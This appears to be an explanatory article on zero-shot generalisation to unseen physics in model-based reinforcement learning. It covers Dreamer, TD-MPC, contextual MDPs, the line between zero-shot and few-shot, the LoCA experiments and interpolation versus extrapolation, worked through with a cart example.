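# Zero-shot generalisation to unseen dynamics in model-based reinforcement learning

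## Learned world models and environments whose physics varies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose which action to take. Zero-shot generalisation to unseen dynamics means acting well, without further training, after the rules that determine those effects have changed.

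A cart on a level, frictionless track shows the problem at its smallest. A motor pushes the cart with a force u, and at regular intervals a controller picks a new u so as to bring the cart to a target speed and hold it there. If v is the speed now, m the mass and dt the time between decisions, Newton's second law gives the speed at the next decision:

v' = v + (u/m) dt

The agent never receives this formula. It learns by pushing a 1 kg cart and recording the resulting speeds. A load then raises the cart's mass to 2 kg. The motor, track and target stay the same, but each push now changes the speed by half as much, and the learned model still predicts the response of the 1 kg cart. The same kind of change occurs in larger machines when an arm picks up something heavy, a motor wears, or a walking robot steps from tiles onto ice.

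### States, policies and returns

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a transition function T(s' | s, a). The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that s' depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the cart, the state is v, the action is u, and T assigns probability 1 to the speed given by the formula. The reward could be minus the squared difference between v and the target speed.

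A policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return, and the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. Discounting favours policies that reach rewards sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

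Often the agent receives only an observation that reveals part of the state. For example, a single camera image shows where a cart is but not how fast it is moving. The agent then needs some memory of earlier observations and actions to act well.

### Two uses for a world model

A model-free agent uses its experience to update its policy or value estimates directly. On the cart, it learns which force has led to high reward at which speed, without representing what a push does. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes a model-based agent as alternating between learning, when it fits a model to its experience, and planning, when it simulates experience with that model. The learned model, which predicts the dynamics and often the rewards too, is called a world model. The usual reason for adding one is to reduce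 the data needed. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) notes that recent model-based methods perform comparably to model-free ones with a fraction of the data.

In decision-time planning, an agent runs its world model before every action. The common version for continuous control is model predictive control. Starting from the current state, the planner samples a batch of short action sequences. On the cart, one sequence might be to push hard for three steps and then coast. The model predicts the states and rewards that would follow each sequence, and the planner adds up the rewards. It then shifts its sampling towards the sequences that scored well and samples again. After a few rounds, the agent executes only the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new observation and plans again. Each new plan therefore starts from the cart's measured speed rather than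 a predicted one, so prediction errors have only a few steps to build up.

In background planning, the model generates simulated trajectories, which the literature calls imagined, and the policy trains on them. The agent then acts by applying the policy without search, which is much faster per decision than decision-time planning. Alver and Precup compared the two approaches in theory and in small illustrative experiments. Classical decision-time planners, which store their models and values in tables, did worse than background planners. Modern ones did as well or better, including when the task changed after training. One of the reasons Alver and Precup give is that a decision-time planner can still improve on its earlier policy at test time. It can do so only as far as its model is right. When the physics changes, such a planner would benefit at once from a corrected model, whereas a policy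 trained on imagined trajectories stays fitted to the old physics unless it receives some information about the new physics.

### Dreamer

Dreamer is the best-known background-planning agent, and much of the work on changed physics builds on it. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third version, which outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The agent has three neural networks that learn at the same time: a world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates returns.

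The world model keeps two things in memory at each time step t. The recurrent state hₜ is a deterministic running summary of the episode so far. The stochastic state zₜ is a random sample that stands for what the current observation xₜ adds to the summary. A step goes like this:

1. The sequence model updates the summary from the previous step: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. The dynamics predictor guesses the stochastic state before any observation comes in: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). This guess is the prior.
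3. The encoder works out the stochastic state with the observation in hand: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). This is the posterior.
4. From hₜ and zₜ together, further networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the observation.

Training on stored experience makes the reconstructions and reward predictions more accurate. It also shrinks the difference between the prior and posterior distributions, which the loss measures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One loss term trains the prior to predict the posterior, and a second, weighted a tenth as heavily, trains the posterior to be easier to predict. The second term could remove information from the representation, because a representation with no information is perfectly predictable. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch both terms off when the divergence falls below a small threshold.

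The actor and critic learn in imagination. Starting from states that the encoder computed from stored experience, the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates h, and the prior supplies ẑ, because an imagined step has no observation to encode. The process runs for 16 steps. The critic's estimate v stands in for everything beyond them, and the training target at each step mixes that estimate with the predicted rewards. For as long as the episode continues it is

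Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

where λ sets the mixture. The actor shifts towards actions whose targets beat the critic's expectation. Meanwhile it also acts in the real environment, without any lookahead, and the new experience goes into the store from which the world model learns. Then the loop repeats.

When the physics changes in deployment, the posterior uses real observations, which reflect the new physics. The prior receives no observations directly, and the actor has already been trained on the prior's forecasts, which reflect the old physics.

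The newest version, Dreamer 4, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer (the architecture behind large language models). Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on recorded play of the video game Minecraft. It then obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having practised in the game. Prasanna and colleagues used the third version, as did Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*.

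### TD-MPC

TD-MPC is the main counterpart that plans at decision time. Its second version, *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), has five learned parts: an encoder that turns observations into a compact latent state, a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state, a reward predictor, a value predictor and a policy that proposes promising actions to the planner. It has no decoder, so it never reconstructs observations and learns only what helps to predict rewards, values and its own future latent states. The planner runs model predictive control on these latent states and adds the predicted value at the end, so a three-step plan scores r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + γ³Q̂. Each new plan starts from the previous one, shifted by a step. The same hyperparameters were used for 104 tasks, and a single large network learned 80 of them at once. However, the network receives a learned label for each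 task, so these results don't show how it handles unannounced changes in physics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control and lists robustness and reliability in deployment as open problems.

### Physics as a context

A Markov decision process has one transition function, but describing the cart both with and without its load takes two. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) adds a context c, which the environment sets at the start of each episode and which stays fixed until the end. The paper was motivated by websites, whose visitors behave differently depending on age, gender or device. The site may not know these facts, and they do not change during a visit. Each value of c defines an ordinary Markov decision process, all of them share the same states and actions,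 and the transition function becomes T(s' | s, a, c).

One could include c in the state instead. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this in its formal definition, requiring c to stay fixed within an episode. Hallak and colleagues thought this was a mistake for learning, because the enlarged state space splits into parts that no action connects. For example, a 1 kg cart never becomes a 2 kg cart during an episode.

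A physical property counts as context if it stays constant throughout an episode, and as part of the state if it changes. Prasanna and colleagues give the example of a wheeled delivery robot. The mass of its load is context because it stays the same for the whole trip, while the friction of the ground is part of the state because it changes as the robot drives. Friction would also be context for a robot that spends each episode on a single surface.

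In the general framework, the context can also alter the rewards, observations and starting states. Röder and colleagues isolate changes in physics by using a narrower version, in which the transition function varies with the context but the reward function stays the same. The cart fits this version because its context m enters the transition function T(v' | v, u, m), while the target speed does not depend on the load.

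Kirk and colleagues define a generalisation problem by a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. The agent trains only on contexts from C_train, and its score is its expected return over C_test. In the opening example, C_train is {1 kg} and C_test is {2 kg}. The definition does not guarantee that the problem can be solved. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct collections in which the training contexts provide no information about the test contexts, so every method relies on some assumption about how contexts are related. For the cart, the assumption would be that all masses obey one formula with one number changed. An agent trained only at 1 kg has no data from which to learn that.

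It also matters whether the agent has access to the context. A context is observed if the agent receives its value as an input, for example from a scale under the load. With only a few possible values, the agent could learn a separate model for each, but mass is continuous, so the agent has to generalise from the masses seen in training to new ones. In Dreamer, the simplest way to supply the value is to append it to the observation. However, only the encoder reads observations, so during imagination the mass is available only through the model's internal state. Prasanna and colleagues also built a version in which the sequence model, the actor and the critic all receive the context directly.

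A hidden context is one that the agent must infer or ignore. An agent cannot tell a cart's mass from its speed alone, but it can infer the mass from how much a push changes the speed. Memory therefore helps even in a task that is fully observed apart from the context. Hallak and colleagues observe that an agent loses some reward in each new episode until it has identified the context, so its total shortfall against an agent that knows the context from the start keeps growing with the number of episodes. More training does not remove this loss. A context can also be observed in training and hidden afterwards. For example, the mass is known in a simulator but may be unknown on a real robot, in which case a policy that needs it as an input is of little use.

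### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains an agent across many sampled contexts without telling it which one it is in. For the cart, the trainer draws a new mass from some range at the start of every episode. Roboticists use the technique to transfer policies from simulation to hardware. According to Kirk and colleagues, a wide enough spread of simulated contexts makes the real one more likely to be close to one the agent has trained on. Dreamer needs no modification for this. Prasanna and colleagues trained the standard agent across 100 sampled values of a physical quantity, such as gravity or the strength of a simulated walker's actuators.

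A policy that reads only the current speed has to apply one rule to every mass, so the best it can learn is a compromise, unless it also has memory and can learn to treat a heavy cart differently from a light one. In Dreamer, that memory is the recurrent state h. Röder and colleagues consider this a weak point because the recurrent state has a fixed size and has to hold the motion of the body, the noise and the context all at once, and because the clues to the context may take much of an episode to accumulate. This is part of their case for their own component, a separate network that infers the context. Prasanna and colleagues are more hopeful about the standard agent. They argue that a model-free policy under domain randomisation has only the reward to learn from, whereas Dreamer's world model has to predict observations, so its training should favour picking up whatever distinguishes one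 context from another.

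## Zero-shot and few-shot: where the line falls

A Dreamer agent that has trained on carts of many masses may work out the mass of a new cart from its first few pushes, and then adjust how hard it pushes. It learns about the test environment during the test, although its weights don't change. This still counts as zero-shot generalisation under the standard definition, but common descriptions of the term appear to exclude it.

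### One test episode, with memory

The definition comes from Kirk and colleagues, who call the problem zero-shot policy transfer. It builds on their division of contexts into a training set and a test set. The learner may interact with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps and episodes. In the video-game suite Procgen, for example, it gets 25 million steps on 200 levels. It must then produce a policy that chooses each action from the history of the episode so far:

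π : (o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ) → aₜ

Here o, a and r are observations, actions and rewards. The policy's score is its expected return in a single episode, averaged over the test contexts:

J(π) = E[return of π in one episode with context c], with c drawn from C_test

Nothing the agent finds out in one test episode can help it in another, because the score covers one episode. Within an episode, the policy reads the history, so it can act differently in the same state at step 50 than at step 1, after seeing what its pushes do.

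In setting the scope of their survey, however, Kirk and colleagues rule out "any additional training in or data from the test environment instances". Taken literally, this would exclude memory of the test episode and even use of the current observation, since both rely on data from the test environment. Later they state that a policy may adapt within its one test episode, and they give a subsection to methods that do so. They regard "training" and "learning" as contentious words and base the definition on the objective instead, so any mechanism is acceptable if the policy comes from the training contexts and the score comes from a single test episode. The two passages agree if the ban applies only to data gathered before the scored episode begins.

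Prasanna and colleagues want adaptation without further training or access to the reward signal, whereas the histories in Kirk and colleagues' definition include rewards. The difference matters little when only the dynamics change. In the cart example, the change in speed after a push is enough to determine the mass, and the reward adds no information because it depends only on the speed.

### Meta-reinforcement learning and the meaning of a shot

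Meta-reinforcement learning is mainly concerned with few-shot adaptation. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning part or all of the algorithm that produces a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning learns the policy itself. An inner loop turns experience of one task into a policy for that task. An outer loop runs the inner loop on many training tasks and adjusts it so that the resulting policies get more reward. The inner loop is then meant to need very little experience of a new task. The survey notes that the outer loop needs far more training data than ordinary learning, and that because it fits the inner loop to the training tasks, the result may work less well on tasks unlike them.

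Their example is a robot chef that arrives in an unfamiliar kitchen. If its owner can spare the time, it may open cupboards for a few episodes before anyone expects dinner. Let the robot have H episodes in one kitchen, of which the first K are free. Its objective is then

J = E[G_{K+1} + G_{K+2} + … + G_H]

where G_i is the return in episode i. K is the "shot" in few-shot. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), the source of a widely used gradient-based method known as MAML, has the same convention: in K-shot reinforcement learning the agent may use K episodes from the new task, with their rewards, to adapt.

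Setting K = 0 and H = 1 leaves one episode, in which every reward counts and the inner loop can use only that episode's data. Beck and colleagues also point out that an inner loop and the policy it adapts can be treated as a single history-dependent policy, which is the kind of policy in Kirk and colleagues' definition. Zero-shot policy transfer is therefore a special case of meta-reinforcement learning, with the added condition that the test contexts come from a separate set. It differs from few-shot adaptation mostly in how many episodes the agent gets and which of them count towards the score, so the same network can be evaluated both ways. RL², an early meta-reinforcement-learning method, uses a recurrent network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. Researchers usually compare it with methods that need several episodes, but Kirk and colleagues note that it often does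 well within the first.

There is also a middle case, with K = 0 but several episodes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations that add up the return over the first k attempts at a task. An agent may deliberately do badly on the first attempt if what it learns raises its return later, so the total is a poor measure of zero-shot performance unless researchers also report the first attempt separately.

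### Hard cases

The terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" combine three questions: what data the agent got from the test environment, whether collecting that data counted against its score, and whether its weights changed. The answers often support different labels, and the hardest case to label is an agent that takes gradient steps during the test episode.

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that does this. Their gradient-based adaptive learner, GrBAL, has a learned dynamics model with weights θ and chooses actions by model predictive control. At every timestep it looks back at the last M transitions and takes one gradient step:

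θ′ = θ + ψ ∇_θ (1/M) Σ log p_θ(s_{m+1} | s_m, a_m)

A gradient step of size ψ changes the model's weights from θ to θ′, making the last M transitions more probable under the model. The planner uses θ′ to choose one action. The agent then discards θ′, returns to θ, and repeats the procedure with the window moved forward by one time step. Training chooses θ and ψ so that a model adapted to one short stretch of experience predicts the next stretch well. A second version, the recurrence-based ReBAL, replaces the gradient step with a recurrent network that keeps its weights fixed and updates a hidden state.

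The window is short. It covers 32 steps of a 1,000-step episode for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 16 steps of a 500-step episode for the ant, a simulated four-legged walker. Nagabandi and colleagues tested both with a joint or leg disabled that had always worked in training. GrBAL outperformed a similar model with no adaptation. It also outperformed a model that took gradient steps at test time without having trained for them, which suggests that the benefit comes less from the gradient step itself than from the earlier training that made a single step useful. All of that training took place in the training contexts. (In some further tests a leg failed halfway through a run. Strictly speaking that is not a new context, because a context stays fixed for a whole episode.)

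An agent at the other extreme never changes its weights but gets its data in advance. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen world model up to 256 transition records, which they collected by taking random actions in the target environment before the task began. The records greatly improved the model's predictions. The table compares these agents with some simpler ones.

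| Agent | Data from the test environment | Does collecting it count against the score? | Do the weights change? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | The current observation | There is nothing to collect | No | Zero-shot |
| Recurrent policy | Everything so far in the scored episode | Yes | No | Zero-shot, with within-episode adaptation |
| Agent told the new gravity, as in Prasanna and colleagues | The value of the context, plus the scored episode so far | The value comes free | No | Zero-shot, with observed context |
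| GrBAL (Nagabandi and colleagues) | The last 16 or 32 steps of the scored episode | Yes | Yes, for one step at a time | Zero-shot, with within-episode adaptation |
| ReBAL (Nagabandi and colleagues) | The last 16 or 32 steps of the scored episode | Yes | No, only a hidden state | Zero-shot, with within-episode adaptation |
| Frozen model with 256 records (Yan and colleagues) | 256 random-action transitions from before the task | No | No | Few-shot |
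| Fine-tuning over several episodes | Several whole episodes | Usually not | Yes, and they stay changed | Few-shot |

Weight changes don't reliably separate zero-shot from few-shot methods. GrBAL updates its weights at every step but still belongs with the zero-shot methods, where Kirk and colleagues list it. The frozen model belongs with the few-shot methods, because an agent has to act in the new environment before scoring starts. Counting shots in episodes also obscures how much data a method uses. The 256 records would fill only about a quarter of one half-cheetah episode, but they are eight times the window that GrBAL uses.

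When an agent is given the parameters of the new dynamics, such as gravity, someone must first obtain those values. A scale can weigh a robot's load before the robot sets off. The strength of a worn motor can't be read directly, and the obvious way to measure it is to run the motor, which amounts to collecting test data. Results with observed context therefore show how well an agent can use the parameters once they are known.

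### Reversed controls

A thought experiment shows how much these distinctions can matter. A cart stands in the middle of a track, with its target at the right end and a drop at the left end. The agent has two commands, L and R, and each sends the cart all the way to one end, so the first command settles the outcome. In one context R drives the cart right, and in the other the motor's wires are swapped, so R drives it left. The two contexts are equally likely and look identical.

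Suppose the agent chooses R with probability p. It succeeds with probability p if the wires are normal and 1 − p if they are swapped, so its overall chance of success is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

The p cancels, so every policy succeeds half the time. Better training cannot help, even if it gives the agent a perfect model of each context. Memory does not help either, because the agent has nothing to remember at the first step.

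Suppose the agent also has a third command, a nudge that should move the cart a centimetre to the right. By trying the nudge and seeing which way the cart goes, the agent learns which command leads to the target. If it tries the nudge during the scored episode, this is zero-shot generalisation with within-episode adaptation. If a technician lets it try the nudge beforehand, this is few-shot adaptation. If the technician instead tells the agent that the wires are swapped, this is zero-shot generalisation with observed context. The success rate is 100% in all three cases, and the labels differ only in when and how the agent learns about the wiring.

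Whether exploration is scored can change the agent's behaviour once nudging carries a penalty. Suppose success earns 1 and nudging incurs a penalty of c. In a scored episode, nudging earns 1 − c and guessing earns ½ on average, so the agent should nudge only if c is below ½. In an unscored period, it should nudge however large c is. Beck and colleagues note more generally that unscored exploration leads agents to learn riskier ways of exploring. An agent trained this way may be a bad choice for controlling a machine that can break.

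*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) generalises the idea behind the example. It shows that even a fully observed problem becomes partially observed when an agent trained under a limited number of conditions meets unseen ones. The agent on the track can see exactly where the cart is but not which environment it is in, and the best behaviour has to take account of that uncertainty.

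Without the nudge, 50% is the best success rate an uninformed agent can achieve, so that score is not evidence of a brittle model. An agent that knows the wiring succeeds 100% of the time, but no learning method could close that gap of 50 percentage points. The fair comparison is with the best policy that has the same information. That policy is easy to work out for two contexts and two commands but can rarely be worked out for a walking robot, so experiments tend not to show how much of a measured loss was avoidable.

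### Why score the first episode?

Kirk and colleagues give two main arguments for studying zero-shot generalisation. One concerns safety at the moment of deployment:

1. Current deep reinforcement learning is often too unsafe, or needs too much data, to learn from scratch in the real world.
2. Much of the training therefore has to take place in simulation or on recorded data.
3. The deployment environment will differ from the one in training.
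4. An agent that performs badly when someone first switches it on is not safe to deploy, even if it would improve later.

So performance before any learning on site matters. The first premise is the most likely to go out of date. Nagabandi and colleagues also trained GrBAL on a small six-legged robot, using about 30 minutes of real data from each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf), and the robot then coped with a missing leg, slopes and a load to pull. That is not much data, but the robot gathered it by moving at random, with a separate safety policy to keep it inside the test area, and few people would let a car or a full-sized humanoid learn that way. The last premise does not depend on the first, because a fast learner with a bad starting policy is still dangerous for its first few seconds.

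The other argument is that a single fixed model that works well everywhere needs checking only once. In high-stakes uses, someone will probably have to verify or audit the model, which will be expensive, and they would have to do it again after each update.

This clearly counts against fine-tuning on site, but it is less clear how far it counts against within-episode adaptation. GrBAL's weights change at every step, but always from the same starting point and by the same rule, so an auditor could in principle approve the procedure. However, the auditor would then have to consider every model that one gradient step could produce. A recurrent policy has a milder form of the same problem, since its weights are fixed but its behaviour depends on what has happened so far. A memoryless policy is the easiest to check but the least able to cope with a hidden change.

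The auditing and safety arguments favour different methods. Yan and colleagues' frozen model is suited to auditing, but it needs up to 256 random actions in the new environment before it starts work, and avoiding such actions is the point of the safety argument. GrBAL needs no such preparation, but it is awkward to audit. Anyone who cites both arguments for "zero-shot" methods in general should say which one applies to a given method.

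The main objection is that some changes cannot be known in advance. The swapped wires are the clearest example, and Kirk and colleagues themselves accept that no policy can generalise to arbitrary contexts. Real machines have less extreme versions of the problem. Nagabandi and colleagues say that their robot's construction makes it impossible to reproduce the same dynamics twice, and its parts also wear out. Grigsby and colleagues use an extreme test problem, ColorGrid, whose cells can be rearranged so that any two may be neighbours. A nine-by-nine grid has 81 factorial possible layouts, and nearly every move is unpredictable until the agent has explored. Judging an agent there by its first steps would make little sense, and they give it six episodes.

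The objection works against anyone who expects near-perfect behaviour from the first step or insists on memoryless policies. It is much weaker for the changes that roboticists usually worry about, such as a heavier load or a weaker motor. In those cases the first action is slightly wrong rather than fatal, and its result already gives a good clue to what has changed, so an agent that adapts within the episode can lose very little.

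The remaining hard cases are those where the agent must take an irreversible first action without information about the new dynamics. These cases require measuring the context, collecting data beforehand, or redesigning the machine so that it has a harmless first move. Kirk and colleagues expect that real deployments will often allow the zero-shot requirement to be relaxed, for example by providing a description of the new environment or some data from it, and they see zero-shot methods as a base to build on.

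### What the LoCA experiments tested

Work that evaluates model-based agents with the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test is easy to mistake for evidence about zero-shot generalisation. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) adapted the test from neuroscience experiments on whether animals and people plan with an internal model.

The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2. Reaching T1 initially gives a reward of 4 and reaching T2 gives 2, and the agent trains until it heads for T1 from almost anywhere. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, and the agent trains again, but only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave. The test is whether the agent now heads for T2 when it starts from elsewhere. An agent with a good model and a good planner should, because it only needs to change one number in its model and plan again. A model-free agent has no way to apply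 the change to places it has not revisited.

This worked as intended in a small grid world. A planner with a tabular model headed for T2 immediately, while the model-free method Sarsa(λ) accumulated regret equivalent to about 15,000 training steps of complete failure.

Van Seijen and colleagues applied the test to MuZero, a deep model-based agent known for its results on Atari games, and it failed to adapt effectively. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) then tried a simplified version on DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet, using camera images of a simulated two-jointed arm, and neither agent adapted.

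The reward predictions of DreamerV2's world model showed why. If the agent kept its stored experience, old records of a reward of 4 at T1 outweighed the new ones, and the model kept overestimating T1's reward. If Wan and colleagues cleared the stored experience when the task changed, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports the same dilemma for ordinary Dreamer agents.

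One remedy is to delete old records only from the neighbourhood of new ones, as Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) did in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. The agent lost its outdated records of T1 but kept its knowledge of the rest of the environment, and both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better.

The physics did not change in these experiments, although phrases such as "local environment changes" suggest that it did. Van Seijen and colleagues' general definition allows for a local change in the dynamics, but in the set-up they propose, the two tasks have the same transition function and differ only in the reward at T1. Wan and colleagues and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues keep this design in their later versions. Everything the agent had learned about how the arm moves therefore remained true after the change.

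The agent also trains in the changed task before the evaluation that decides the result, so the test is not zero-shot. It looks a little like a zero-shot test because, during that evaluation, the agent's weights are frozen and it starts from places it has not visited lately. A real zero-shot version would be impossible to pass, because an agent that has never seen T1 give a reward of 1 has no reason to avoid T1.

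The LoCA failures are evidence about continued learning. They show that these agents could not correct one part of a world model without either keeping stale data or losing the rest of the model. Neither these failures nor the later successes show whether DreamerV2 would walk under stronger gravity. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues likewise describe LoCA as an analytical tool for a single capability and say that it is not meant to be a benchmark.

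Few-shot results need the same care, because an agent that walks well after five episodes of fine-tuning may have fallen over throughout the first. A good first episode also doesn't guarantee quick learning afterwards, and Kirk and colleagues suspect there may be a trade-off between initial performance and learning speed.

### Other things called zero-shot

"Zero-shot reinforcement learning" refers to a separate research area in which the reward is new but the physics usually is not. An agent called a behaviour foundation model first learns, without rewards, to pursue many possible objectives in one environment. At test time it receives many states labelled with a new task's rewards, and uses them to infer which objective to pursue. It is called zero-shot because it then acts without further training, even though it has plenty of data. Grigsby and colleagues remark that the approach is by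 design unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, where the agent must do well on its first attempt with no data from the task. In ColorGrid, these models adapted to new rewards as long as the layout stayed the same, but failed once their training covered several layouts. Grigsby and colleagues' method adds a component that infers the dynamics.

In computer vision and language modelling, "zero-shot" usually means that a model does a task without having seen examples of it. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a video predictor on 868 hours of recordings from young children's point of view and used its predictions to estimate motion, depth and object outlines, with no labelled examples of any of these. Despite its title, the paper does not involve an agent that pursues rewards under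 changed physics.

A use much closer to the one defined above appears in work on continual learning, where an agent faces one change after another. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) ask whether a world model can be reused in a new setting without updating its weights. They trained two kinds of model-based agent in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the other rooms. Prediction errors grew when the agent observed its global position and direction, but stayed much more stable when it observed its distances to nearby obstacles. These results measure one-step prediction error, not return, so they don't show how the agent would have acted on the predictions.

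Mesbah and Wu's terms can also mislead. They call layout and location the "physical context" and the rules of motion the "behavioural context", and they vary only the physical context in their experiments. A heavier load on the cart changes how it responds to a push, so in their terms it would belong to the behavioural context, which they leave for future work.

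## Kinds of change and how the gap is measured

Kirk and colleagues sort environments by whether the dynamics, observations, states or reward vary between contexts. A self-driving car can meet all four kinds of change. A wet road reduces tyre grip, so the same braking takes longer to stop the car, which is a change in dynamics. Dusk darkens the camera images, which changes the observations. Another city has a different street plan, which changes the states, and a new destination changes the reward. Moving a wall also changes where a given step leads, but if the state includes the walls, the dynamics stay the same.

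### Appearance and physics

New lighting and a heavier load cause errors in different parts of a world model. In Dreamer, new lighting causes errors in the encoder, but the learned transitions between latent states remain correct. With a heavier load, the encoder still works but the model's predictions are wrong. The remedies differ because the agent should ignore the change in lighting but detect the change in load.

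Titles in this area often don't make clear which problem a method addresses. *Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2023) presents Dr. G, an agent built on Dreamer's architecture. It was trained on simulated robots in front of a plain background and tested with videos playing behind them. On a walking task with a maximum score of 1,000, ordinary Dreamer scored about 1 with the easier set of videos and Dr. G scored 902. Dr. G learns to match lightly and heavily altered versions of the same image, which trains it to ignore whatever the alteration added. Its "recurrent state inverse dynamics" component is a network that predicts which action came between two imagined states. The robots' masses, joints and motors never changed, so the result measures generalisation to new appearances. *VIGOR* (2026) also addresses appearance, and raised Dreamer's average return on control tasks from 635 to 768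 under changes such as new camera positions, backgrounds and light colours.

Some changes affect both appearance and physics. Prasanna and colleagues varied the pole length in CartPole, where a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright. A longer pole both swings and looks different. They tested a Dreamer agent that had trained on a single length. On lengths far from that one, it scored 0.995 when its observations were numbers and 0.059 when they were images, on a scale where 1 is expert level. The physics was the same in both tests, so the change in physics alone cannot explain the lower score with images.

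### New values, new combinations and new mechanisms

Changes in dynamics also differ in how far they depart from the training data. For an agent that has trained on carts of several masses, an unseen mass is a new value of a familiar quantity. If the agent has also trained in wind, but only with a light cart, a heavy cart in wind is a new combination of known mechanisms. A spring that ties the cart to one end of the track is a new mechanism, because it exerts a force that depends on the cart's position, which no value of the mass can reproduce.

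Yan and colleagues tested examples of each kind of change in MechanismGrid, a grid world whose hidden rules alter what the movement commands do. Their tests were few-shot, but the same distinctions apply to zero-shot tests. Models that had not trained on commands rotated by 90 degrees predicted 34% of moves correctly under that rotation when given no transition records from the test environment, and 99% when given 256. For models trained on single rules and tested on unseen pairs of rules, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%.

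The case closest to a new mechanism was a "row gate", which blocks some horizontal moves. When the models received the records, their overall accuracy rose from 67% to 87%, but their accuracy on the blocked moves fell from 53% to 0.4% because they predicted that the agent would pass straight through. The rise in overall accuracy therefore did not show that the models had learned the gate.

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) studies new mechanisms directly, using ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of novel games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Annotations show which rules operate in each transition, so the study can measure how many times a model must encounter a rule before predicting its effects. The model keeps training as it plays, so this is not a zero-shot test.

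### Interpolation and extrapolation

When two quantities vary, each context is a point on a plane. Kirk and colleagues use friction and gravity as their example. In training, either friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. With friction on the horizontal axis and gravity on the vertical axis, the training contexts form the top and right sides of a square, which meet at (1, 1).

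Interpolation means testing at unseen points on those two sides, such as (0.7, 1). Combinatorial interpolation means testing inside the square, at points such as (0.5, 0.9), where each value is familiar but the pair is not. Extrapolation means testing outside the square. The point (0.2, 0.5) extrapolates in friction only, and (1.1, 1.5) extrapolates in both quantities.

Kirk and colleagues also describe the region of combinatorial interpolation as the convex hull of the training set, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. For these two sides, the hull is only the triangle where friction plus gravity is at least 1.5. Their own examples, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), fall outside it, so the range of each quantity defines the region better.

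Prasanna and colleagues trained on 100 pairs of values drawn from the whole rectangle, so their tests don't include combinatorial interpolation. They tested inside the rectangle, outside it in one quantity, and outside it in both. They call the second case "inter+extrapolation", and Röder and colleagues, who use a similar protocol, call it "mixed". It is a form of extrapolation, because one of the two values lies outside its training range. Röder and colleagues' main extrapolation scores pool tests that vary one quantity with tests that vary both, which are probably not equally hard.

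Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered quantity to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve unordered options, then extrapolation along an ordered quantity, and finally unseen unordered options. A broader training range helps even if the test values still lie outside it. Varying the quantities at the same time in training also helps, because the agent can then learn that they are independent.

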